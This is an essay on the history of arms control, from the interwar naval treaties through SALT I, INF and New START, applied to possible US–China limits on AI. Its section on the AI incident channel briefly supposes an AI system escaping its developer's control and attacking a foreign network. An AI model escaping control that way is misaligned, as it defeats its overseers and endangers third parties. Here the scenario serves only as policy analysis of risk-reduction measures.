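Battleships suited a closed deal on all these counts. They took years to build, so a country that cheated had little chance of finishing one before its rivals noticed. They were also enormous, and shipyards usually built them in the open. The British Admiralty expected to hear "from one source or another" about any new battleship or submarine, and American officials thought capital ships were easy to count and hard to hide. Spies could miss a few thousand extra tons on a ship, but the extra tonnage gave only a small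 advantage. Italy and Japan built cruisers above the 10,000-ton limit without bringing down the treaty system.

Diplomats could do much of the checking. In December 1922, before the treaty was in force, Hughes published a dispatch in which the American ambassador in Tokyo said that Japan had suspended work on four unfinished capital ships and partly dismantled eleven others, according to *Naval Armaments*, a newspaper report of the time.

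Coe and Vaynman treat the naval treaties as closed deals, but the label does not fit perfectly. Each power had to tell the others when it laid down a replacement ship and give its dimensions, and such reports are a form of cooperation in their model. The reports revealed little that a naval attaché could not find out, so the exception hardly affects the argument.

Submarines are a more serious problem for the theory. Coe and Vaynman predict a closed deal whenever a state's own intelligence is good enough, and the Admiralty thought its intelligence on submarines was good enough. Yet the powers could not agree to limit submarines in 1922, because France and Britain wanted different things. They agreed in 1930, without any great advance in spying, once France's consent was no longer needed. Adequate intelligence made a naval agreement possible, but the powers still had to settle how much each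 would be allowed.

### Why armies and air forces stayed unlimited

A state whose own intelligence is too weak for a closed deal may still be able to make an open deal, which also relies on inspections or other cooperation from the state being watched. Open deals face the transparency–security trade-off. No deal is possible if inspections thorough enough to deter cheating would also reveal so much that the inspectors' government would rather attack or arm than keep the agreement. The trade-off is worst for weapons that are small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, and for sites that contain other secrets.

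Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in Iraq after 1991. Inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security organisation that had hidden his weapons programmes. That organisation also protected Saddam's life, and the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. Iraq obstructed the inspectors even though it had suspended its programmes by 1996. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was still hiding something, and the United States invaded in 2003.

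Between the world wars, aircraft were hard to limit because civilian planes could be converted to military use. Hughes left naval aircraft out of his proposal for this reason, according to *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921). A factory that made passenger planes could switch to bombers, and spies could not tell how quickly. Armies were hard to limit for a similar reason, since a country with conscription could call up many trained men at short notice. In the model's terms, secret arming was more likely to succeed and harder to detect.

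Inspectors could have checked compliance with the treaties. Allied officers had supervised Germany's disarmament after 1919, and Britain and France thought the system worked. Germany had accepted inspection because it had lost the war, but when governments discussed general limits on land and air forces, the victors had to consider admitting inspectors to their own bases.

Britain would not accept inspections. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. A year later its political head spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to help defend France against a German attack, and an inspection would have shown how little help it could send. The United States feared that inspections would reveal the defences of the Philippines to Japan.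 But France would not accept limits without inspections, because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker.

The powers could in theory have avoided inspections by banning all motorised vehicles, including civilian ones, since spies could have spotted any that a country kept making. Coe and Vaynman mention this possibility and note how much it might have cost the civilian economy.

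In December 1930 a commission of the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, completed the *Draft Convention*, a plan to cap the average number of people serving in land, sea and air forces. It became the basis for a world disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in 1932. Germany demanded equal treatment, and in October 1933 Adolf Hitler withdrew Germany from the conference and the League. The talks then gradually ended.

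The trade-off explains only part of this failure. By late 1933 Germany had a government determined to rearm, and no inspection system would have satisfied it. France also wanted firmer promises of military help, which inspectors could not provide. The dispute over inspections better explains why the powers made so little progress in the decade before Hitler, when Germany was weak and most governments wanted to save money.

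### How Japan ended the system

Many Japanese officers had never accepted the ratio, and their resentment of it grew into a political crisis over the London treaty. The government ratified the treaty over the objections of the naval staff, and in November 1930 an ultranationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who died the following year. Officers who opposed the treaties gradually took control of the navy. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and announced in 1933 that it was leaving the League, so it had less and less reason to value good relations with the other naval powers.

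In 1934 Japan demanded the same total limit as the United States and Britain. Both refused, arguing that they had oceans and distant territories to defend, and that equality would make Japan dominant in East Asia. On 29 December Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty. Under Article XXIII, one country's notice ended the treaty for all five after two years, so its limits expired on 31 December 1936, along with most of the London treaty.

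Japan walked out of the last naval conference in January 1936. The United States, Britain and France then signed a successor treaty, the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (text at NavWeaps), which restricted the size of ships and guns but not the number of ships. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns. Foreign intelligence had been good at counting battleships but was much worse at measuring one that a government was determined to hide. Japan built the *Yamato* behind screens, and the United States did not learn the true size of its guns until late in the Second World War.

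Nobody punished Japan for leaving, since it had followed the treaty's withdrawal procedure. The League had no role in enforcing the naval limits, and the United States did not belong to it. The other powers could only resume building warships, which they did. In 1940 Congress voted to expand the American navy by about 70%, far more than Japan could match. Katō had been right that the treaty protected Japan from American industry, but his successors focused mainly on the fact that it ranked their country third.

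### What the powers gave up

According to Premise 3 of the argument about AI, limits would require the United States and China to give up something they value. The naval treaties show that this need not prevent an agreement. Neither the United States nor Japan began a new battleship between 1922 and 1936, and Britain built only two. All three were leading naval powers that measured their strength by their battleships, and no higher authority enforced the limits.

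The powers may have given up less than it seems. Many of the scrapped ships were old, Congress might never have paid to finish the new ones, and Britain could hardly afford a race. The $330 million the United States had already spent on unfinished ships is a poor measure of its sacrifice, because that money was gone whatever Hughes decided. Its sacrifice was the value the ships would have had if finished, minus the cost of completing them.

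The great powers made considerable sacrifices under the 1922 treaty. Some of the ships the United States gave up were more than 80% complete and would have been fairly cheap to finish. Britain gave up its naval supremacy, and Japan accepted a ratio that its own staff thought too low to win a war. The United States also gave up the chance to outbuild everyone and the right to fortify islands that Japan captured in 1941 and 1942.

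A similar bargain would be harder for AI than it was for battleships. A battleship earned nothing, so cancelling one saved the government money, whereas a limit on frontier AI would cost companies revenue and governments tax. AI is also more like the aircraft of the 1920s than the battleships, because the same system can serve a civilian customer or an army. If secret development could succeed quickly, a rival would need a better chance of detecting it, as in the worked example. A treaty that fixed today's ranking would also give whichever country was behind the same grievance that Japan had. Japan stayed in the naval treaties as long as it did partly because the other powers had agreed in return to a freeze on Pacific bases.

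## American and Soviet limits on their own nuclear forces

In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop adding to their long-range nuclear forces. Talks on this freeze failed, and both countries kept building. In 1972 the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced an agreement, SALT I, that capped many of the same weapons. The last of the treaties that followed expired in February 2026. These agreements are the closest precedent for a limit on AI in the United States and China, because two hostile powers restricted the weapons they valued most when nobody else could force them to.

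### From the failed freeze to SALT I

The 1964 proposal covered intercontinental and medium-range missiles, bombers and missile defences. The United States asked for inspections in both countries, and the Soviet Union refused. According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials did not really want inspectors either. They worried that Soviet visitors would learn how American warheads worked and which devices helped the warheads get past defences. But without inspectors they could not have told whether the Soviet Union was complying, so no deal was possible with or without inspections.

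SALT I consisted of two agreements, both signed in May 1972. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and at sea for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors each, a limit they later reduced to one site. Each side monitored the other with its own intelligence, especially satellites, rather than inspectors, and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring. Satellites could reliably see silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited launchers.

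Coe and Vaynman credit satellites for the success of SALT I after the failure of 1964. They misdate SALT I to 1979, the year of its successor, SALT II, and American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960, four years before the failure. But the pictures became much sharper and more frequent during the 1960s, so better satellites could still explain why the United States stopped insisting on inspections.

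The balance of forces had also changed. In 1964 the United States had several times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union, and a freeze would have preserved its lead, an objection Coe and Vaynman mention only in a footnote. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more missile launchers, about 2,350 against 1,700, while the United States had more bombers and was ahead in putting several warheads on one missile. Satellites made it possible to verify a limit on launchers, and this rough parity made the limit acceptable to Moscow. Comparing two negotiations cannot show whether satellites or parity mattered more.

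Limits on launchers did not restrict the number of warheads on each missile. The United States had begun to deploy missiles with several warheads in 1970, the Soviet Union followed, and the number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled during the decade. The naval powers had similarly moved from battleships to cruisers after 1922.

The ABM Treaty was the larger sacrifice, because both countries were already building missile defences and each gave up the chance to protect its whole territory. Each did so partly because it expected the other to respond to any defence with more missiles. This resembles an assurance game, since each preferred to go without a national defence as long as the other did too.

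### A treaty that needed inspectors

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went further than SALT I. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* notes that it was the first agreement in which the superpowers reduced their nuclear arsenals and eliminated a whole category of weapons. It banned ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The ban covered the Soviet SS-20, which could hit much of Europe, and the American Pershing II, which threatened Soviet leaders in Moscow with very little warning.

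These missiles were small, and their launchers could move at night to avoid detection by satellites. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", with almost unrestricted access to any missile-related site. The Soviet Union refused because it thought the inspectors would study weapons that the treaty did not cover.

American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own inspection proposal. It would have given Soviet inspectors the same rights in the United States, where they might have learned about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. Critics called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let the Soviet Union inspect even a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended dropping on-site inspections altogether. Coe and Vaynman add that Washington had sometimes proposed inspections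 insincerely during the Cold War, expecting Moscow to refuse and take the blame.

In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the negotiators worked on a narrower procedure. One Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 and the SS-25, a longer-range missile that remained legal. The two missiles had identical first stages and left the factory in closed canisters. Opening every canister would have revealed the design of the SS-25, so American engineers developed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that measured the second stage, where the missiles differed, and showed little else. The Soviet Union received the right to monitor the gate of one American plant.

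Inspectors also checked each side's initial declaration, watched missiles being destroyed and confirmed that bases had closed. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, inspectors could visit listed sites at short notice 20 times a year at first, then 15 and finally 10, until inspections ended in 2001.

By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, of which NATO counts 1,846 as Soviet and 846 as American. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could still hide a few. They could tolerate this because each side had thousands of long-range warheads that the treaty did not cover, so some hidden SS-20s would have changed the balance very little.

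The scanner reduced the risk of spying, but Soviet leaders had also come to think they had exaggerated that risk. In August 1986 the government was considering inspections of conventional forces. At a Politburo meeting that month, the chief of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, warned that foreigners would "see all that shame", meaning the disorganised state of Soviet divisions in Europe. The political leaders overruled him. Foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze later wrote that the military had opposed inspections mainly to hide its own failings. By April 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev was offering the Americans more intrusive inspections than they wanted.

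How severe the transparency–security trade-off seemed therefore depended partly on who described it. Officials can call something a security risk when it mainly threatens their own positions. An AI company might have similar reasons to exaggerate what an inspector would learn from its data centres, although some of its secrets would certainly be worth stealing.

### How doubt about a rival can help

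In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that political uncertainty helped the Soviet Union and the United States make this deal in 1987, even though neither trusted the other. When a rival's domestic politics are changing, other governments become less sure that its past conduct predicts what it will do next. This uncertainty can lead to an agreement in two ways.

Vaynman calls the first route *hedging*. Two states that expect each other to show restraint may not need a formal agreement. If one becomes less predictable, they may put their restraint in writing and exchange some information, in case the relationship gets worse. In the second route, *risking*, two states have no agreement because each expects the other to cheat. If one becomes less certain that the other will cheat, a deal may become worth trying, but only with strict monitoring.

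As an invented example, suppose a state gains 4 from mutual restraint, loses 6 if its rival cheats, and gets 0 if there is no restraint. Exchanging reports lowers its payoff by 0.3 but reduces the loss from cheating to 4, because the state finds out sooner. Inspections lower its payoff by 1 but reduce the loss to 1.

| Chance that the rival will comply | Informal restraint | Deal with reports | Deal with inspections | Best choice |
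|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.5 | 3.3 | 2.75 | Informal restraint |
| 80% | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 | Deal with reports |
| 45% | −1.5 | −0.7 | 0.25 | Deal with inspections |
| 10% | −5.0 | −3.5 | −1.5 | No restraint |

A state hedges when its confidence that the other side will comply falls from 95% to 80%. If that confidence rises from 10% to 45%, the state takes a risk, even though it still thinks cheating is more likely. An agreement can therefore make sense between states that remain enemies.

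In the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own nuclear forces. In September 1987, President Ronald Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel room and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had also been studying Reagan's political position, including the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republican losses in the 1986 elections. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably made the treaty possible.

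This explains the timing better than the scanner does, since the Soviet Union's attitude to inspections changed along with its leadership. But uncertainty only makes an agreement more likely, and the political change that encourages a government to sign can later encourage its successor to leave, as when the United States withdrew from the Iran deal after one election.

Vaynman has collected about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. The count includes the Non-Proliferation Treaty and agreements that victors imposed on defeated enemies, such as the Treaty of Versailles. It therefore supports the claim that states can agree on limits more strongly than the claim that equals often limit themselves.

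### What happened when one side broke the rules

The Security Council could not have punished either superpower, because each had a veto. The INF Treaty created a Special Verification Commission where the two governments could discuss complaints, but the commission had no power to settle them. The injured side could protest, build the banned weapons itself or leave after six months' notice.

The United States had already shown how easily a power could leave such a treaty when it withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 to build missile defences. Russia could not prevent the withdrawal, but the next day it declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based intercontinental missiles.

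The INF Treaty ended after a longer dispute. The United States accused Russia of testing and deploying a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, with a range the treaty banned. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the US government brought the matter to Congress in 2011 and raised it with Russia in 2013. Russia denied the breach and made its own accusations, including that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles.

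In 2017 the Trump administration adopted a plan to press Russia to comply with the INF Treaty. But in October 2018, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Post-INF Treaty Crisis*, the president suddenly announced that the United States would leave the treaty. It suspended its obligations on 2 February 2019 and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia could have saved the treaty in that time by destroying its 9M729 missiles, but it did not, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

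Each government blamed the other for the end of the INF Treaty. The State Department's announcement dates the Russian violation back to at least the mid-2000s (reproduced in Equipo Nizkor, *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty on August 2, 2019*, 2019). Secretary of State Mike Pompeo called Russia "solely responsible for the treaty's demise" (quoted in Bugos, *Completes INF Treaty Withdrawal*, 2019). Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov stressed that Washington had started the withdrawal (*opening remarks at the briefing*, 2019).

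The threat to rearm was weak. The United States had no comparable missile ready to deploy and would have needed allies willing to host one. The Pentagon was asking for nearly $100 million to develop three new systems, according to the Arms Control Association. Leaving the treaty also freed Russia to deploy openly what it had allegedly been building in secret. Leaving the treaty to rearm made more sense as a response to China, which was not bound by the treaty and had built a large force of the missiles it banned. Trump cited both China and Russia when he announced the withdrawal.

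Reciprocity worked much better in the INF Treaty's first years, when each side had missiles in place that the other badly wanted removed. A threat to end a treaty deters cheating only if the cheater expects to be worse off without the treaty, and by 2018 Russia apparently preferred having the banned missiles to keeping the treaty.

### New START without inspectors, then without a treaty

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed launchers each. It also limited each to 800 launchers in total, deployed or not, so that neither could keep a large reserve for a sudden expansion.

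Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that Russia would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and future talks included Britain and France. Russia stopped sending data on its forces and missile tests, and the United States responded by withholding similar information.

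Both countries nevertheless said they would respect the numerical limits. Working without inspections, the State Department found no large Russian breach after the suspension, although it thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the limit of 1,550 warheads during parts of 2024. Such a small excess would hardly have affected either country's ability to retaliate, and the United States did not respond by adding warheads.

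In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year after the treaty expired, without verification. Trump called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. According to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026), officials had reportedly held talks in Abu Dhabi on a six-month informal understanding. Six days after the treaty expired, Lavrov said that Russia would stay within the limits only as long as the United States did.

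The United States objected partly to what the treaty left out. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, complained that it did not cover Russia's larger stock of shorter-range, or tactical, nuclear weapons. RFE/RL quotes him calling a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026". China refused to join talks on reductions, saying the two countries with much larger arsenals should cut theirs first.

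Without limits, each side could add warheads to missiles and bombers it already has. The Federation of American Scientists estimates the possible increases as follows.

| Force | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 more warheads | About 400 more |
| Submarines | 400 to 500 more, over many months | 200 to 300 more |
| Bombers | Up to 800 weapons, hundreds of them within days or weeks | Hundreds, relatively quickly |

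These reserves can help enforce a limit, because each government knows that the other could respond to an increase. They can also start an arms race if either government loads extra warheads as a precaution. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, told the Senate that Russia might add warheads faster than the United States if both abandoned the limits.

Six months after the treaty expired, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported that the two countries were not holding talks on the subject. Russia had also stopped treating arms control as separate from other disputes. Shortly before the expiry, Ryabkov said that strategic talks would require a broad improvement in American policy towards Russia. China did something similar in 2024, when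 it suspended nuclear talks over American trade restrictions and arms sales to Taiwan.

### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has four short points, and the last is about nuclear weapons. The leaders repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

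The declaration contains no limits on weapons, no date for the dialogue and no means of verification. It does not mention a successor to New START, the wars in Ukraine and Iran, or AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders announced no plans for arms control talks, and that Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not compel anyone to comply.

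The leaders promised only to talk about their own arsenals. They were firmer about the International Criminal Court, which has issued an arrest warrant for Putin, agreeing that it "must not abuse" its jurisdiction.

China had the least reason to accept a limit. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads and those of the United States and Russia at more than 5,000 each. Equal reductions would leave China far behind, while an equal ceiling would either require the other two to make enormous cuts or allow China to keep building. In *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit* (Cole, 2026), William Yang, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, says China avoided committing itself to three-way negotiations it considered unfair. Its position resembles the Soviet Union's in 1964, when a freeze would have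 preserved an American lead.

Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told AP that at best the meeting might start a process leading to sustained talks.

### Does arms control fail when states need it most?

The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control is paradoxical. States arm because they have political conflicts, and if a conflict is serious enough that they might fight, they will refuse limits that could put them at a disadvantage. States that trust each other enough to accept such limits probably don't need them. On this view, the INF Treaty resulted from the Cold War easing and did little to ease it.

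Much of this history supports Gray. SALT I did not limit multiple warheads, one of the most important new weapons of its time. The INF Treaty came after Gorbachev had decided to improve relations with the West, and New START lost its inspections, its data exchanges and finally its legal force as relations worsened. In 2023 members of the House Armed Services Committee, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, objected that unenforceable agreements "do nothing to enhance U.S. security".

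Some of the evidence is harder for Gray to explain. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I while American forces were fighting a Soviet-backed government in Vietnam, and the ABM Treaty in that package restricted defences both countries had wanted to build. Russia also stayed close to New START's limits from 2023 to early 2026, while the United States was arming Ukraine against it. That treaty may have restricted them little, if neither wanted many more deployed warheads, but both had hundreds of extra warheads they could have loaded and a reason to fear what the other would do next.

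Gray was right that rivals rarely give up a weapon they think will decide their conflict. But they can still save money and avoid dangerous surprises by limiting weapons that would not give either side a decisive lead. Vaynman's argument also allows for a government that is unsure enough of its rival to want inspections but hopeful enough to try an agreement.

### The conditions behind these limits

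Rough parity helped the United States and the Soviet Union agree to limits because neither had to accept permanent inferiority. Their forces could still differ. Under SALT I, a Soviet advantage in launchers offset American advantages in other areas. A country that expected to take a decisive lead in AI might prefer to keep racing.

The superpowers also chose to limit things they could count. Satellites can photograph large data centres as well as missile silos, but a limit on data centres alone could push companies towards more efficient training methods, much as a limit on launchers left the superpowers free to add warheads. The INF scanner is a more encouraging example, because engineers found a measurement that gave inspectors the information they needed to verify the treaty and revealed little else.

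The size of the arsenals also made cheating less dangerous, because a few hidden missiles would have changed little. AI developers may not have that margin of safety. If a few months of secret training could produce a system that greatly sped up further AI research, even a brief violation might give the violator a lasting lead.

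## What the United States and China have agreed on AI, and whom it restricts

Since 2024 the leaders of the United States and China have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The American treasury secretary says they have also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. All these promises concern the two countries' own conduct, and none restricts a third state or a non-state group. The two countries have no agreement on AI comparable to SALT I or the INF Treaty.

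| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | Source of the wording | What either side must stop or avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Statements by both governments | Leaving that decision to AI |
| Beijing, May 2026 | The governments will hold talks on AI | Chinese foreign ministry | Nothing |
| Washington, September 2026 | They will set up a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Statements by both governments | Nothing |
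| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans will take part in military decisions that use AI | Spoken remarks by the treasury secretary | Perhaps starting a major military operation without a human decision |

### Human control over nuclear weapons

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They compared their approaches to managing its risks, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). China also protested against American restrictions on its AI industry, and the talks produced no joint document.

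President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments then published a sentence affirming the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The leaders also called for prudence in developing military AI.

The promise applies to the weapons both countries value most, but it required almost no change from the United States. The Biden administration had already promised in its 2022 review of nuclear policy to keep a human "in the loop", including for actions critical to informing the president's decision. China moved further, at least diplomatically, because two months before Lima it had declined to endorse a declaration with similar language that about 60 countries supported at a conference on military AI in Seoul.

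A government might want to automate the decision to launch nuclear weapons, which the Lima promise rules out. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system to pass on launch orders if an attack killed its leaders, and a country with a small arsenal could be tempted to automate the whole process. The leaders did not define human control, and both countries can still use AI to detect an attack and recommend a response, which might leave a president only minutes to approve the response it proposes. Neither country can inspect the other's command system. The promise has not spread to the other nuclear powers, since a reference to human control was dropped from the draft document at the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

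### The dialogue and the incident channel

Trump and Xi agreed during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In mid-September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks", Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop*. Officials held a first AI dialogue that month during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the dialogue, according to the Chinese outlet National Business Daily (2026).

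Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and each government published its own summary afterwards. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two countries would set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government used the ordinary term. The White House promised another exchange "by November", and the Chinese government promised one "in November".

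Neither government promised to stop, slow or disclose anything. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would tell the other. The governments also had not said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

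A channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Tsinghua CISS, an international security centre in Beijing, warns that governments could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. If an American AI system escaped its developer's control and attacked a Chinese network, a quick explanation might avert a reprisal. But a channel only helps if the other side answers, and in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

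Some people on the Chinese side want a stricter arrangement. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will China and the US discuss in November's AI dialogue?"). People close to the Chinese negotiators told the account that the two sides had left specific questions for November because time was short in September. The article's list starts with how to define a serious risk, followed by which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information. The article also calls for rules on what happens when a government fails to report.

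A duty to report would be the first real obligation in these agreements, though a modest one. It would also create a mild form of the transparency–security trade-off, because a warning would expose a company's failure and might reveal what an unreleased model can do.

It is doubtful that the November round took place. When a reporter asked for a date on 8 October, a foreign ministry spokesperson referred them to the responsible department, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (2026). On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would cover the sharing of testing methods and a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 24 November Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the China–US AI dialogue discuss next?"), published by the Chinese outlet Caixin, still described the round as due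 that month. Neither government appears to have announced by 5 December that the round had taken place or been postponed. Officials may have talked privately in Shenzhen, since Bessent travelled there with Trump.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the same day they issued the three-way declaration with Putin. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces the Chinese account of the bilateral meeting. Xi called for closer coordination against the security risks of AI and said AI must always remain under human control. Trump named AI as an area for cooperation, along with farm products and energy. The account contains nothing about military decisions.

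That part comes from Bessent, who described it on American television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions from the same interview: humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and no major operation should begin without a human involved.

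The broadest of these versions could require a person to approve each attack by a drone that picks its own targets. Under the narrowest, a general could order an offensive and leave every later attack to machines. That would restrict governments very little, since it is hard to imagine one wanting a machine to decide whether to start a war. No published text appears to settle which version the leaders accepted.

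*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports a broader agreement on AI safety, but the Chinese account does not support this. BigGo Finance, a news aggregator, also reports that the leaders agreed to maintain their trade truce, which Reuters described as still undecided. The claim about guardrails therefore needs better evidence.

If Bessent's account is right, the leaders extended the Lima promise from nuclear weapons to other major uses of force. Bessent said they could agree because the promise had "nothing to do with competition". It would not stop either country from building more capable AI or putting it in more weapons.

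### When China is the outsider

The United States already leads an effort to restrict AI abroad, but it targets China rather than third countries. Since October 2022, the United States has controlled sales of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers. The Netherlands and Japan tightened controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023.

Restricting chip sales to China, an outsider, has also cost the United States money. When the US government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge. The administration allowed the sales again that summer, and in December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200.

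On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again, according to AsiaOne. The new measures also affect chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that the H200 remained the best chip China could buy with a licence, but that Chinese companies were ordering few of them while they tried to build their own. China has export controls too. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many electronics manufacturers need, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

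American officials treat their lead in AI as a form of security. Bessent called it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. Trump told reporters in September that "Whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported.

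Taken literally, that condition would allow an agreement. The United States is ahead, so it could accept some restraint without falling far behind, especially if China accepted the same. The chip controls have a more demanding aim, which is to keep China behind. China has good reason to reject a limit that would preserve this gap, as the Soviet Union rejected the freeze the United States proposed in 1964.

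One response is to keep the dispute out of the talks. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical practices that would exclude export controls, policy on open-source models and access to American models. It also recommends delegations that combine senior officials with technical experts, and notes that the Geneva talks of 2024 stalled. The six powers negotiating with Iran also made progress by setting aside their wider disputes.

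There is some evidence that the two governments can discuss AI while keeping chips out of the talks. In November 2026, Xi met Trump only days after the chip controls tightened and asked for more coordination on AI, although China had suspended nuclear talks in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes the meeting as warm despite the friction. But the first AI dialogue took place within the trade negotiations, so either government could easily make further talks depend on chips or tariffs. Excluding chips would also remove the concession China probably wants most.

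### Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, criminals and other states

Under an AI agreement similar to those on Syria and Iran, the two countries would act together to keep dangerous capabilities from others. The strongest case for one concerns biological weapons. Tsinghua CISS notes the worry that AI could give small groups or even individuals abilities that once required an advanced state laboratory, and argues that neither country would benefit. A disease used to attack one country could spread to the other.

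China and the United States would also be applying a rule they have already accepted. Both belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, whose members promise not to help anyone acquire biological weapons and to prevent their production on their own territory. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council had likewise already accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention when they made Syria follow it in 2013. But the biological treaty has no inspectors, and China and the United States have each voiced suspicion about the other's laboratories.

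The shared interest in stopping cyberattacks is weaker. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, lists cyberattacks by non-state groups among the most pressing dangers, according to the newsletter aisafetychina. Criminals hack companies and hospitals in both countries, but the two governments also hack each other and may want the tools they would deny to criminals.

An earlier agreement shows how difficult this can be. In September 2015 Xi and President Obama promised that neither government would conduct or support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye reported the following year that Chinese intrusions had fallen sharply, although the decline had begun before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise.

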